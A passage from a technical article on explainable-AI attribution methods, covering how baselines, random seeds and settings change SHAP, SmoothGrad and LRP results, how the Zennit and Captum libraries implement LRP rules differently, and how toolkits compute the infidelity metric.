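and their sum is 1 − ab, which is always the correct change in output. With a = 0, every value of b gives a total of 1. Setting b = 0.5 gives (0.75, 0.25), and b = 3 gives (2, −1), where the second feature appears to count against the output.

The corresponding choice in SHAP is the background data, the rows from which the software draws values for absent features. For this function, a background of one row (a, b) gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients with that row as the baseline. With several rows, SHAP averages the scores that each row would give alone, so a background of (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5).

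To save time, a user might replace the two rows with their average, (0.5, 0.5). The scores then fall to 0.375 each and add up to 0.75. The average output over the original rows was 0, but the output at the average row is 0.25, so there is less change to explain. Again, the software has made no error. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without describing the background data does not fully specify what the values measure.

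The right reference depends on what someone wants to know. A rejected loan applicant might ask why their score was lower than the average applicant's, or why it was lower than the scores of people who got the loan. These questions need different background data and can have different answers.

### Samples, seeds and noise

More computation can reduce approximation error, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about baselines. If software computes the example above from the baseline (0, 0) in 50 equal steps and uses the slope at the start of each step, it gives each feature 0.49. Here the error shows in the sum, which is 0.98 instead of 1. Methods that average random samples converge more slowly. Their error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it to a quarter takes about 16 times as many samples.

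In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen presented what they called the first systematic study of how a method's settings affect its attribution maps. They tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Their four classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each, trained to resist small, deliberately harmful pixel changes. For most tests, they computed a reference map with default settings, changed one setting and measured how similar the new map was to the reference.

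LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed was different. SmoothGrad's maps changed as the number of noisy copies rose from 50 to 800, and they were highly sensitive to the amount of noise. Adding copies can bring SmoothGrad closer to its theoretical average, but that average depends on the noise level.

The sliding-patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in the prediction. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a picture in which a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide. Patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide gave blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball hardly affected the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. Users therefore need to know the important object's approximate size in advance.

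Very similar maps can receive different scores. Changing the patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost the same, but for the two ordinary classifiers, the score for locating the object had a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of its mean.

Averages over a dataset hide much of this variation. Bansal and colleagues computed the average insertion score for each LIME setting they tried. Changing the number of superpixels, the patches of similar pixels that LIME switches on and off, moved this average about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. But a new seed may still raise the score for one photograph and lower it for the next, and if these effects are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs makes them about 42 times smaller. So a method's average score can be very stable even when a rerun gives a doctor a noticeably different heatmap for one patient.

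Smoothing can also hide real differences between models. As the number of SmoothGrad samples increased, the average similarity between the ordinary ResNet-50's maps and the plain gradient maps of its robust version rose by a factor of up to 1.4. Yet the two networks behave quite differently, with the ordinary one classifying 75.6 per cent of ImageNet validation images correctly and the robust one 56.3 per cent. A reader who saw only the smoothed maps might think the networks rely on more similar evidence than they do.

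The size of these effects depends on the range of settings in each test. For one method that learns which parts of an image to blur, Bansal and colleagues compared the default of 300 optimisation steps with as few as 10. One would expect a map from an unfinished optimisation to look different. Both architectures are also convolutional networks, while many current image classifiers are transformers.

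*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass of LRP and similar methods as a game between two players and derives a new method, the Routing Game, with several adjustable settings. One setting, the "temperature", controls whether credit follows a few strong paths or spreads over many. The evaluation, on a transformer, used 50 images to tune every method with adjustable settings, trying 2,021 configurations in total, and then scored the best of them on 565 other images.

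The table gives the attribution localisation scores for a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, where higher is better.

| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, tuned | 0.517 | 0.498–0.536 |
| LRP-γ, tuned | 0.644 | 0.628–0.660 |
| AttnLRP, tuned | 0.644 | 0.628–0.660 |
| Routing Game, reference settings | 0.509 | 0.490–0.528 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.692–0.730 |

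LRP-γ and AttnLRP use different propagation rules but perform equally well once both are tuned. By contrast, the Routing Game's results differ by 0.202 between its reference and tuned settings. It does slightly worse than SmoothGrad with the reference settings and beats every other method in the comparison with the tuned ones. If someone compared a carefully tuned new method with other methods left at their defaults, much of the new method's advantage could come from the tuning.

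Tuning the Routing Game for localisation also made it worse in other ways. The tuned version was much more sensitive to small changes in the image than the reference version (0.729 against 0.166, where lower is better), and it did worse at pixel flipping. So its lead in localisation does not make it the more faithful method.

*Playing the Network Backward* computed its confidence intervals by resampling the test images, with one set of trained weights and one chosen configuration per method. The intervals indicate how much the score might change with other photographs, but not how much it would change after retraining the network or tuning on another 50 images. On ResNet-50, the tuned Routing Game scored 0.719 and LRP-γ scored 0.711. This difference is statistically significant, but it might not persist after retraining.

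### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined what happens when different methods explain the same prediction of the same model. They interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. Four of these look at the k most important features in each explanation:

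- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement requires a shared feature to have the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations.

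The measures can score the same two explanations very differently. Suppose one method explains a loan decision by income (+), debt (−), age (+) and job (+), in that order of importance, and another by debt (−), income (+), job (+) and age (+). For the top three features, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3, because income and debt appear in both lists with the same signs. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0, because no feature has the same position in both lists. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.6 and the pairwise rank agreement is 4/6. Whether the methods disagree depends on whether the user needs the main reasons or their exact order.

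Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the methods often gave conflicting explanations. In a separate online study, they showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Many used rules of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew better or the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is particularly poor for finding errors in a model, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected cue will look wrong.

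One reply is that many of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things, as even a linear model shows. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks x₁ first because a small change in x₁ has the larger effect on the output. Gradient × input gives (2, 10), which ranks x₂ first because x₂ contributes more of the output of 12, measured from zero. Both rankings are correct, so the choice of method depends on which quantity matters.

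The choice of output to explain can even reverse the sign of an attribution. A classifier with two classes turns its raw scores z₀ and z₁ into probabilities that depend only on the difference z₁ − z₀. If one network has z₁ = x and z₀ = −x, and another has z₁ = −2x and z₀ = −4x, the difference is 2x in both, so they always give the same probabilities. But the gradient of z₁ with respect to x is +1 in the first network and −2 in the second. If the raw score is explained, x therefore appears to count for class 1 in the first network and against it in the second, while explaining the probability gives the same attribution for both.

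Something similar may have happened in Bensmail's neural networks. In 79 of the 100 splits, the SHAP attributions of a few of the 100 networks (three on average) formed a separate group that pointed largely the opposite way from the rest, although these networks had almost the same accuracy as the others. The SHAP attributions explained the raw score of one class, whereas the LIME attributions explained the probability and formed no such group. Bensmail therefore warns that the reversed attributions alone do not show that these networks had reversed their preference between the classes.

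The reply that two attributions differ because they answer different questions works only where someone can say how the questions differ. It does not cover two LIME runs that differ only in their seed, or two estimates of the same Shapley values from too few samples, since those should agree. It also gives little help to a loan applicant who asks which facts mattered most, because that question has several correct answers until someone chooses the output to explain and the reference case to compare it with. If the user does not choose them, the library's defaults determine which answer the applicant gets.

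## How software libraries implement layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of computations, so its results can depend heavily on library defaults. Libraries differ in which propagation rules they contain, which ones they apply by default and whether they rewrite the network first. Two papers can therefore report "LRP heatmaps" with quite different values for the same network and photograph.

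### The propagation rules

Take a neuron j with input activations aᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and a bias bⱼ. Input i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron adds these contributions and the bias to get zⱼ. The original rule, LRP-0, divides the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ] · Rⱼ

Anders and colleagues, who wrote the PyTorch library Zennit, point out that LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input, which gives poor explanations because gradients in deep networks are often noisy. Later rules change the fraction to reduce the noise. LRP-ε adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

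Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so the total shrinks on its way to the input. LRP-γ keeps the total but favours positive weights. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a bias, this gives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

LRP-αβ treats the positive and negative contributions separately:

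Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁻] · Rⱼ

The total relevance stays the same if α − β = 1. The z-plus rule is the special case α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

The box rule is for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels with a known lowest value l and highest value h. It measures each pixel's contribution from whichever of the two extremes would make the neuron's output lower:

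Rᵢ = Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nₖⱼ] · Rⱼ, where nᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ − l · wᵢⱼ⁺ − h · wᵢⱼ⁻

These rules can give quite different results even for a single neuron. Suppose it has activations (1, 1), weights (3, −2) and no bias, and receives relevance 1. Its contributions are 3 and −2, which sum to 1. LRP-ε with ε = 1 divides them by 2 instead of 1, so the shares are 3/2 and −1. LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive weight to 6, so the new sum is 4 and the shares are 6/4 and −2/4.

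| Rule | Setting | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | none | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-ε | ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| LRP-γ | γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ | α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z-plus | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box | pixel range 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box | pixel range −3 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

For this neuron alone, LRP-0 gives the most accurate description. Setting input 1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting input 2 to zero raises it by 2. The z-plus result does not show the effect of input 2.

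The other rules are useful in deep networks because LRP-0's positive and negative scores can grow with each layer. LRP-0 turned a relevance of 1 into scores whose absolute values add up to 5. If each input were the output of another neuron of the same kind, with its own separate inputs, the absolute values would add up to 25 after two layers and 125 after three, although the signed total would still be 1. A heatmap made of large scores that nearly cancel looks like noise. With z-plus, the absolute values add up to 1 at every layer, but the heatmap shows no evidence against the class.

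Every rule in the table ranks input 1 above input 2. Pixel flipping uses only this order, so it would give all the rules the same score. A metric that uses the sizes of the relevance values, such as infidelity, would not score them all the same.

### Settings within a rule

Even the same rule can give different results, because most rules have adjustable settings. According to Zennit's documentation, ε is 0.000001 by default, but people sometimes use larger values, which do more than prevent division by zero. At the default, the example neuron's scores are still 3 and −2 to five decimal places, so LRP-ε is practically LRP-0. If a paper reports "LRP-ε" without the value of ε, readers can't tell whether ε was the default or a larger value.

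Some implementations scale ε to the layer. One script that a Zennit user posted on GitHub adds 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's outputs to the denominator. For a layer consisting only of the example neuron, this makes the denominator 1.25 and the scores 2.4 and −1.6. An ε of 0.25 is therefore relative to the layer's outputs in that script, but an absolute number in Zennit's own rule.

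The sign of ε also affects the scores. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, which documents an LRP package for the Julia language, gives a formula that adds ε to the denominator without matching its sign to that of zⱼ. If zⱼ is −1 and ε is 0.5, matching the signs gives a denominator of −1.5 and shrinks the scores, but the formula as printed gives −0.5 and doubles them. With the package's default ε of 0.000001, the difference is negligible unless zⱼ is extremely close to zero.

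Biases absorb relevance in the same way as ε. If the example neuron had a bias of 1, zⱼ would be 2 and LRP-0 would give 1.5 and −1, the same scores as LRP-ε with ε = 1 and no bias. The other half of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. Zennit users can set a rule to treat biases as zero, which restores the scores of 3 and −2.

LRP-αβ has two sign conventions. Anders and colleagues require α + β = 1, which works if β is negative. Zennit's documentation also says that α and β must sum to one, and adds that neither may be negative, but its defaults of α = 2 and β = 1 instead satisfy α − β = 1, the condition for the formula above. Only the description is wrong, but a reimplementation based on it would reject the library's defaults.

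The box rule needs the range of the pixel values after preprocessing. Image classifiers usually receive normalised pixels, with the average colour subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. With the standard ImageNet values, the range is about −2.12 to 2.25 for red and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue. The example code in an early version of Anders and colleagues' article uses −3 to 3, which suits the random numbers it feeds to the network but is wider than the range of real photographs. The wider range has little effect on the example neuron, but as the range grows, the neuron's two scores approach 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the pixel values are. A very wide range therefore produces a map that reflects the weights more than the picture.

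### Composites

Researchers rarely use one rule throughout a network. According to Zennit's documentation, LRP-0 is most common in the upper layers (near the output), LRP-ε in the middle layers and LRP-αβ in the lower layers. An assignment of rules to layers is called a composite, and Zennit provides several. One of them, EpsilonGammaBox, applies the box rule to the first convolutional layer, LRP-γ to the other convolutional layers and LRP-ε to the fully connected layers.

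The tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models* for Captum, another PyTorch library, also assigns rules layer by layer. The two assignments can be compared on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and three dense layers.

| Layers of VGG-16 | EpsilonGammaBox in Zennit | Captum's tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Box | LRP-ε |
| Next six convolutional layers | LRP-γ | LRP-γ |
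| Last six convolutional layers | LRP-γ | LRP-ε |
| Three dense layers | LRP-ε | LRP-0 |

The difference in the dense layers hardly matters if ε is tiny, but seven of the 13 convolutional layers get a different kind of rule. The first layer differs because the tutorial's loop starts at the second layer, which leaves the first with Captum's default. Anders and colleagues present EpsilonGammaBox as recommended practice, and the tutorial refers readers to *Towards best practice in explaining neural network decisions with LRP*. So two researchers could each follow "best practice" for LRP on VGG-16 and compute different maps.

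Rules assigned by layer number also do not transfer from one network to another. In *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a GitHub discussion, a user reported that Zennit's LRP maps for ResNet-50 had almost all their relevance in a few spots. The script that reproduced the problem used one rule for layer 0 and others for layers 1–16, 17–30 and 31 onwards. The last three ranges match those in Captum's tutorial for VGG-16, but ResNet-50 is much deeper, so most of its layers fell into the last range and got LRP-0. This assignment was not the only cause, because a Zennit developer saw a similar problem on the smaller ResNet-18 with EpsilonGammaBox.

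### Why LRP-γ broke down on ResNets

The participants in that discussion traced much of the instability to small denominators. For a neuron with activations (1, 1), weights (2, −3) and no bias, the denominator zⱼ is −1, and LRP-0 assigns the inputs scores of −2 and 3. LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 raises the positive weight to 2.5, so the denominator becomes −0.5 and the scores become −5 and 6. With γ = 0.45 the denominator is −0.1 and the scores are −29 and 30, and with γ = 0.5 the denominator is zero.

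This seldom matters in a plain network, because a ReLU follows the neuron and turns its negative output into zero, so the neuron receives no relevance to pass on. A ResNet has shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output, and the ReLU comes after the addition. A neuron with a negative output can then be part of a positive sum and receive relevance.

One participant proposed a symmetric version of LRP-γ that favours positive contributions when the neuron's output is positive and negative ones when it is negative, so the denominator always moves away from zero. For the neuron above with γ = 0.25, the negative weight becomes −3.75, the denominator −1.75 and the scores −1.14 and 2.14. In the participant's small experiment, this kept the total relevance at the input bounded and made the heatmaps look sensible.

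Zennit's documentation now lists its Gamma rule as a generalised version that also accepts negative inputs. Anyone repeating an older study that used "LRP-γ in Zennit" therefore needs the version number to know which rule the study applied.

The developer also posted a run with γ = 4, labelled as better than the default. In the example, this makes the denominator 7, which is safely away from zero, but the scores become 1.43 and −0.43, so the credit moves from the second input to the first. A setting may therefore make a heatmap look stable by changing what it shows.

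Another participant described an artefact specific to ResNet-50. Some of its shortcut connections halve the resolution by reading only every second pixel in each direction, so relevance propagated back through them reaches only a quarter of the positions. The only remedy the participant knew was to leave those shortcuts out of the explanation. The developer concluded that Zennit could not include a single solution for every case and proposed giving users more control over the stabilising constant.

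### Canonisation

LRP's results depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Software may therefore canonise the network, which means rewriting it into an equivalent standard form, before applying the LRP rules. The most common case involves batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the outputs of the preceding layer. In a trained network the scale and shift are fixed, so software can combine them with that layer's weights and bias and remove the normalisation step.

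Suppose a layer computes h = 3a₁ − 2a₂ and the normalisation then computes y = −h + 2. At the input (a₁, a₂) = (1, 1), h and y are both 1. If y has relevance 1 and the normalisation passes relevance through unchanged, h also receives 1. The z-plus rule, with biases ignored, then assigns all of this relevance to a₁, because only a₁ contributes positively to h.

The merged form, y = −3a₁ + 2a₂ + 2, computes the same function, but now the only positive contribution comes from a₂, which gets all the relevance.

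Setting a₁ to zero raises y from 1 to 4, while setting a₂ to zero lowers y from 1 to −1. Z-plus therefore gives the worse answer in the original form, where it credits a₁ even though a₁ lowers the output. Pixel flipping would detect the mistake, because removing the top-ranked feature should lower the output, but removing a₁ raises it.

The error comes from passing relevance unchanged through a step that reverses the sign. If the normalisation step instead uses LRP-0 and includes its bias in the calculation, h contributes −1 to an output of 1 and receives relevance −1. The z-plus rule then gives a₁ a score of −1 and a₂ a score of 0. This third result for the same function correctly shows that a₁ lowers the output, but it gives a₂ no credit.

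Zennit calls the components that do the rewriting canonizers. MergeBatchNorm merges batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, as in the example. Another canonizer handles the addition at the end of each ResNet block. PyTorch programs normally write this addition as "+", which is not a layer, so no rule can apply to it. The canonizer temporarily replaces the "+" with a summing layer so that a rule can divide the relevance between the block and its shortcut. Zennit includes canonizers for VGG and ResNet models, but a user with a new architecture may have to write one.

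### How Zennit computes a map

Zennit reuses PyTorch's system for computing gradients. A PyTorch network consists of modules, which are roughly its layers. During the forward pass, PyTorch records every operation, and during the backward pass it goes through this record in reverse to compute derivatives. Programmers can attach hooks to modules, which are functions that PyTorch calls at set moments in either pass. Zennit uses hooks to put relevance scores where PyTorch would otherwise put gradients.

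For an image classifier with batch normalisation, the steps are as follows:

1. The canonizers temporarily rewrite the network, for instance by merging the batch normalisation.
2. The composite goes through the modules and attaches a copy of the appropriate rule to each one that matches its criteria.
3. In the forward pass, a hook inserts an extra step just before each of these modules. The step returns its input unchanged, but it gives Zennit a place to intervene later.
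4. The user specifies the relevance at the output, typically 1 for the class in question and 0 for the rest.
5. In the backward pass, one hook stores the relevance arriving at the module's output. When PyTorch reaches the inserted step, a second hook applies the rule and overwrites the gradient with the result, which then travels to the layer below.
6. At the input, the "gradient" that PyTorch returns is the attribution map. Zennit then removes the rules and restores the network.

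An optional component called an attributor runs these passes. The simplest one does a single forward and backward pass. The SmoothGrad attributor repeats both passes for noisy copies of the image, and if the user supplies a composite, the result is a smoothed form of LRP. Occlusion, the sliding-patch method, uses no gradients, so a composite has no effect on it.

This design makes new rules easy to write, but if a composite has no rule for a module, PyTorch's ordinary gradient passes through it without an error message. The resulting map mixes LRP with gradients, and its total may no longer match the relevance at the output. Some rules also temporarily change the network's weights during the backward pass. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* warns that such rules are unsafe when several threads use the same model at once.

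A methods section could specify a Zennit computation in a few lines: VGG-16 with batch normalisation and published weights; Zennit 1.0.0; EpsilonGammaBox with ε = 0.000001, γ = 0.25 and the exact pixel range for each colour channel; batch normalisation merged; biases included; and a starting relevance of 1 at the raw score of the predicted class. Nearly all of these details are missing when a paper states only "We used LRP".

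Zennit also draws heatmaps and saves each one as an image of 8-bit intensities with a separate colour palette, so a user can recolour a map without recomputing it. Eight bits allow only 256 levels, so anyone who will score or cluster the maps later should also keep the original numbers.

### What Captum supports

Anders and colleagues, who wrote Zennit, compare it with other attribution libraries. They describe Captum, a competing package, as supporting only LRP-ε, with no interface for custom rules or for assigning rules to parts of a model. Captum's own material contradicts this description.

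Captum's tutorial lists five rules: LRP-ε, LRP-0, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and an identity rule. It sets them layer by layer on VGG-16 and calls this crucial for getting expressive heatmaps. According to Captum's *LRP* reference page, users can give any layer a custom rule through its "rule" attribute. The source code checks each layer for this attribute before using a default. The tutorial page has a 2025 copyright notice, so the description in Anders and colleagues' article was probably already wrong when the article appeared in January 2026.

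The early version of the article described Captum more accurately. In it, Anders and colleagues called Captum very customisable but said that setting up LRP in the currently recommended way took a lot of work. Captum's code supports this milder criticism. It has no ready-made composites, and it applies a separate LRP-ε rule to batch normalisation instead of merging it. The tutorial switches from ResNet to VGG-16 for LRP because the default rules are not tuned for ResNet.

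Captum uses LRP-ε for every layer type with a default rule, including convolutional, dense and pooling layers. A researcher who runs Captum's LRP with default settings therefore gets roughly gradient × input if ε is small. A paper that reports "LRP (Captum)" without mentioning rules most likely used these defaults. For an unknown layer type without a rule, Captum stops with an error, which is safer than letting the gradient through.

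After every call, Captum also restores the model and deletes the rules from all its layers, including those the user set. If a script sets the rules once and then explains 1,000 photographs one at a time, the code as written applies the chosen rules only to the first photograph and the default LRP-ε to the other 999. This could easily go unnoticed because the default is valid, so no error appears. Explaining the photographs in a single batch or setting the rules again before each call avoids the problem.

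Captum and Zennit also scale their maps differently. In Zennit's example code, the relevance at the output is 1, so the scores in a map add up to about 1 if the rules conserve relevance. Captum multiplies the scores by the network's output, so they add up to about the class score. If two photographs have class scores of 5 and 20, the total for the second map is about four times that of the first in Captum, but about the same in Zennit. The scaling doesn't affect how a single heatmap looks once software has rescaled its colours, but it does affect an average over many maps.

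Captum's documentation wrongly describes the scores as adding up to one and advises users to multiply them by the output for comparison with other libraries. The code already does this, so anyone who follows the advice multiplies twice. This exaggerates the maps of confidently classified images and reverses the signs if the class score is negative.

One of Captum's rules may also differ from the published formula. A user reported on GitHub that the rule for α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only positive weights, whereas the formula keeps only positive contributions. The two give the same result if no activation is negative. But for activations (1, −1) and weights (3, 2), the contributions are 3 and −2, and the formula gives scores of 1 and 0. Both weights are positive, so keeping only positive weights changes nothing and gives scores of 3 and −2, the same as LRP-0.

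Normalised pixels and the inputs to batch normalisation can be negative, so the difference could affect real attribution maps. Zennit's equivalent rule allows for negative inputs. The report is based on one user's reading of the code, but a test with a single neuron like this one would be enough to check it.

### The other libraries

iNNvestigate, built on TensorFlow and Keras, is the closest to Zennit in the comparison by Anders and colleagues. It has the common LRP rules and ready-made composites, but adding new rules or assignments takes considerable effort. DeepExplain, also for TensorFlow and Keras, has only LRP-ε. TorchRay is a PyTorch library without LRP.

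| Library | Built on | LRP rules | Different rules for different layers | Canonisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch | All those above, and more | Yes, with ready-made composites | Yes |
| Captum | PyTorch | LRP-0, ε, γ, αβ, identity | Yes, but the user sets them by hand | No |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow/Keras | Common rules | Yes, with ready-made composites | No |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow/Keras | LRP-ε | No | No |
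| TorchRay | PyTorch | None by that name | No | No |

The last three rows rely on Anders and colleagues' account. Given the mistake about Captum, readers who need one of these libraries should check its current code. TorchRay and DeepExplain are unlikely to have gained features, though, because they have not been maintained since 2019 and 2020, respectively.

TorchRay includes Excitation Backprop, which treats the backward pass as a series of random choices among the neurons that excite the one above. Anders and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the z-plus rule. A study that compared Excitation Backprop in TorchRay with z-plus in Zennit would therefore be comparing two implementations of the same rule, and any difference would come from the software or from canonisation.

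Some toolkits with different names also share the same code. The LRP classes in PnPXAI, a toolkit from OpenXAIProject, extend a general Zennit explainer. FoxAI, from SoftwareMill, imports Captum's LRP along with its epsilon and gamma rules. If PnPXAI and Zennit give the same map, this confirms that PnPXAI calls Zennit correctly, but does not independently check the rule. For results reproducibility, a better comparison is between Zennit and Captum, with both libraries using the same rule at each layer and the same treatment of biases and batch normalisation, and with the totals rescaled to match. Even then, agreement on one network would not rule out differences on another with negative activations or shortcut connections.

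### Measured effects of the choices

Researchers at and around Berlin's Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute did much of the early work on measuring the effect of rules and canonisation. Kohlbrenner and colleagues wrote the 2020 best-practice paper that Captum's tutorial refers to. Motzkus and colleagues (2022) and Pahde and colleagues (2023) studied canonisation, which, according to Anders and colleagues, visibly and measurably improves the quality of attributions. Sebastian Lapuschkin, one of Zennit's authors, co-wrote the Kohlbrenner, Motzkus and Pahde papers. This overlap makes confirmation by other researchers more valuable, though it does not make the results wrong.

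In their 2026 article on Zennit, Anders and colleagues test their software on small images with a planted cue, using the EpsilonGammaBox composite throughout. The test can show whether the whole procedure finds the cue, but not whether another composite would have done better or worse.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Feature salience* that the rule can change a finding. They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, no photographs had watermarks. They then explained the networks' predictions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For each explanation, they divided the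 average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image.

This ratio was typically around 2 with the watermark present and around 1 without it for all five attribution methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. The presence of the watermark explained 67 per cent of the variation for LRP-ε and 54 per cent for LRP-αβ. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless cue in training explained only 3 per cent for either rule.

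Networks trained on photographs whose watermark indicated the class had nevertheless learned to use it. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly highlight conspicuous features of the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

The two rules gave similar results until Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that bright pixels had small numbers and dark pixels large ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. Under LRP-αβ, the watermarked area was still more important when the watermark was present, but under LRP-ε it was now less important. The choice of rule would therefore have changed a researcher's conclusion about whether the watermark attracts attribution.

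The likely reason is that when ε is small, LRP-ε is close to gradient × input, so a pixel's score is roughly its value times the gradient. A bright watermark has large pixel values in the usual encoding and small ones in the inverted encoding, so its scores shrink even if the network treats it the same way. GradientSHAP, which also multiplies gradients by a difference in pixel values, shifted in the same direction as LRP-ε.

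Clark and colleagues took absolute values before computing the ratio, which limits what the experiment can show about LRP. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" might give it positive relevance when explaining "dog" and negative relevance when explaining "cat". Taking absolute values removes that difference, so the training condition may have had a larger effect on the signed maps than the 3 per cent they measured. This does not affect the contrast between LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, because Clark and colleagues treated both the same way.

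How far the result generalizes also depends on the settings. Clark and colleagues used default values for the other methods, but for LRP they used the parameters that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used in 2019 to find a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Their experiment is therefore directly relevant to that well-known case. They did not test a composite such as EpsilonGammaBox, whose box rule measures pixel values from the ends of their range, so a value near zero does not by itself shrink a pixel's score.

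## The same quality metric computed by different toolkits

Researchers usually score their attribution maps with a toolkit too, and several toolkits may offer a metric under the same name. Their scores for the same map can differ widely, so an infidelity of 5 in one paper is not necessarily better than an infidelity of 7 in another. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), Le, Nauta and colleagues surveyed the available toolkits and computed infidelity for the same attribution maps with four pieces of software. For one map, the scores ranged from 1.21 to 24,780.

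### What the toolkits covered

Le and colleagues searched GitHub on 1 December 2022 and found 48 repositories. They added results from a general web search and a conference programme, and dropped software without a metric for explanations. This left 17 toolkits with 86 metrics between them. Twelve were only for evaluation, and the other five, including Captum, were explanation libraries with a few metrics.

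They sorted the metrics by 12 quality criteria from an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues. No toolkit had a metric for five of them:

- covariate complexity, or how complicated the feature interactions in the explanation are
- composition, or the explanation's format and structure
- confidence, or whether the explanation includes information about probability
- context, or how relevant it is to users' needs
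- controllability, or how far users can interact with it

Software may never cover all of these, and Le and colleagues suggest user studies for the last three. The toolkits covered the other seven criteria very unevenly. Quantus covered six, but eight toolkits covered only one each. Most metrics were for heatmaps or lists of feature scores, and only two could score decision trees or rules.

Shared names and categories don't reliably indicate what a metric computes. Le and colleagues treat "Sensitivity" in Captum and "Avg-Sensitivity" in Quantus as the same metric, but according to Captum's *Metrics* reference page, Captum takes the largest change in the explanation, not the average. Le and colleagues also list infidelity under continuity (the stability of an explanation under slight variations), whereas Quantus lists it under faithfulness, so the number of metrics per criterion depends partly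 on who classifies them.

### How infidelity works

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity to test whether an attribution predicts what happens when the input changes. A perturbation I is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution φ predicts that the output will fall by Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ, and the model shows how far it really falls. Infidelity is the average squared difference over random perturbations, so lower is better:

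INFD(φ) = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The user chooses the distribution of I in the formula, and this choice can determine which method scores better. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (½, ½) and gradient × input gives (1, 1). Setting one or both features to zero lowers the output by 1.

| Perturbation | Actual fall | Infidelity of gradient × input | Infidelity of Integrated Gradients |
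|---|---|---|---|
| One feature set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both features set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let S be the second-moment matrix of the perturbations, whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the average of IᵢIⱼ. If S is invertible, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is

φ* = S⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

φ* is the least-squares fit of the output changes to the perturbations. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it approaches the gradient. If the perturbations set single features to zero, multiplying φ* by the input gives single-feature occlusion scores. If they set random subsets to zero, with the subset sizes weighted in a particular way, the same multiplication gives Shapley values. If a researcher evaluates SHAP with this last distribution, no method can therefore score better than exact Shapley values.

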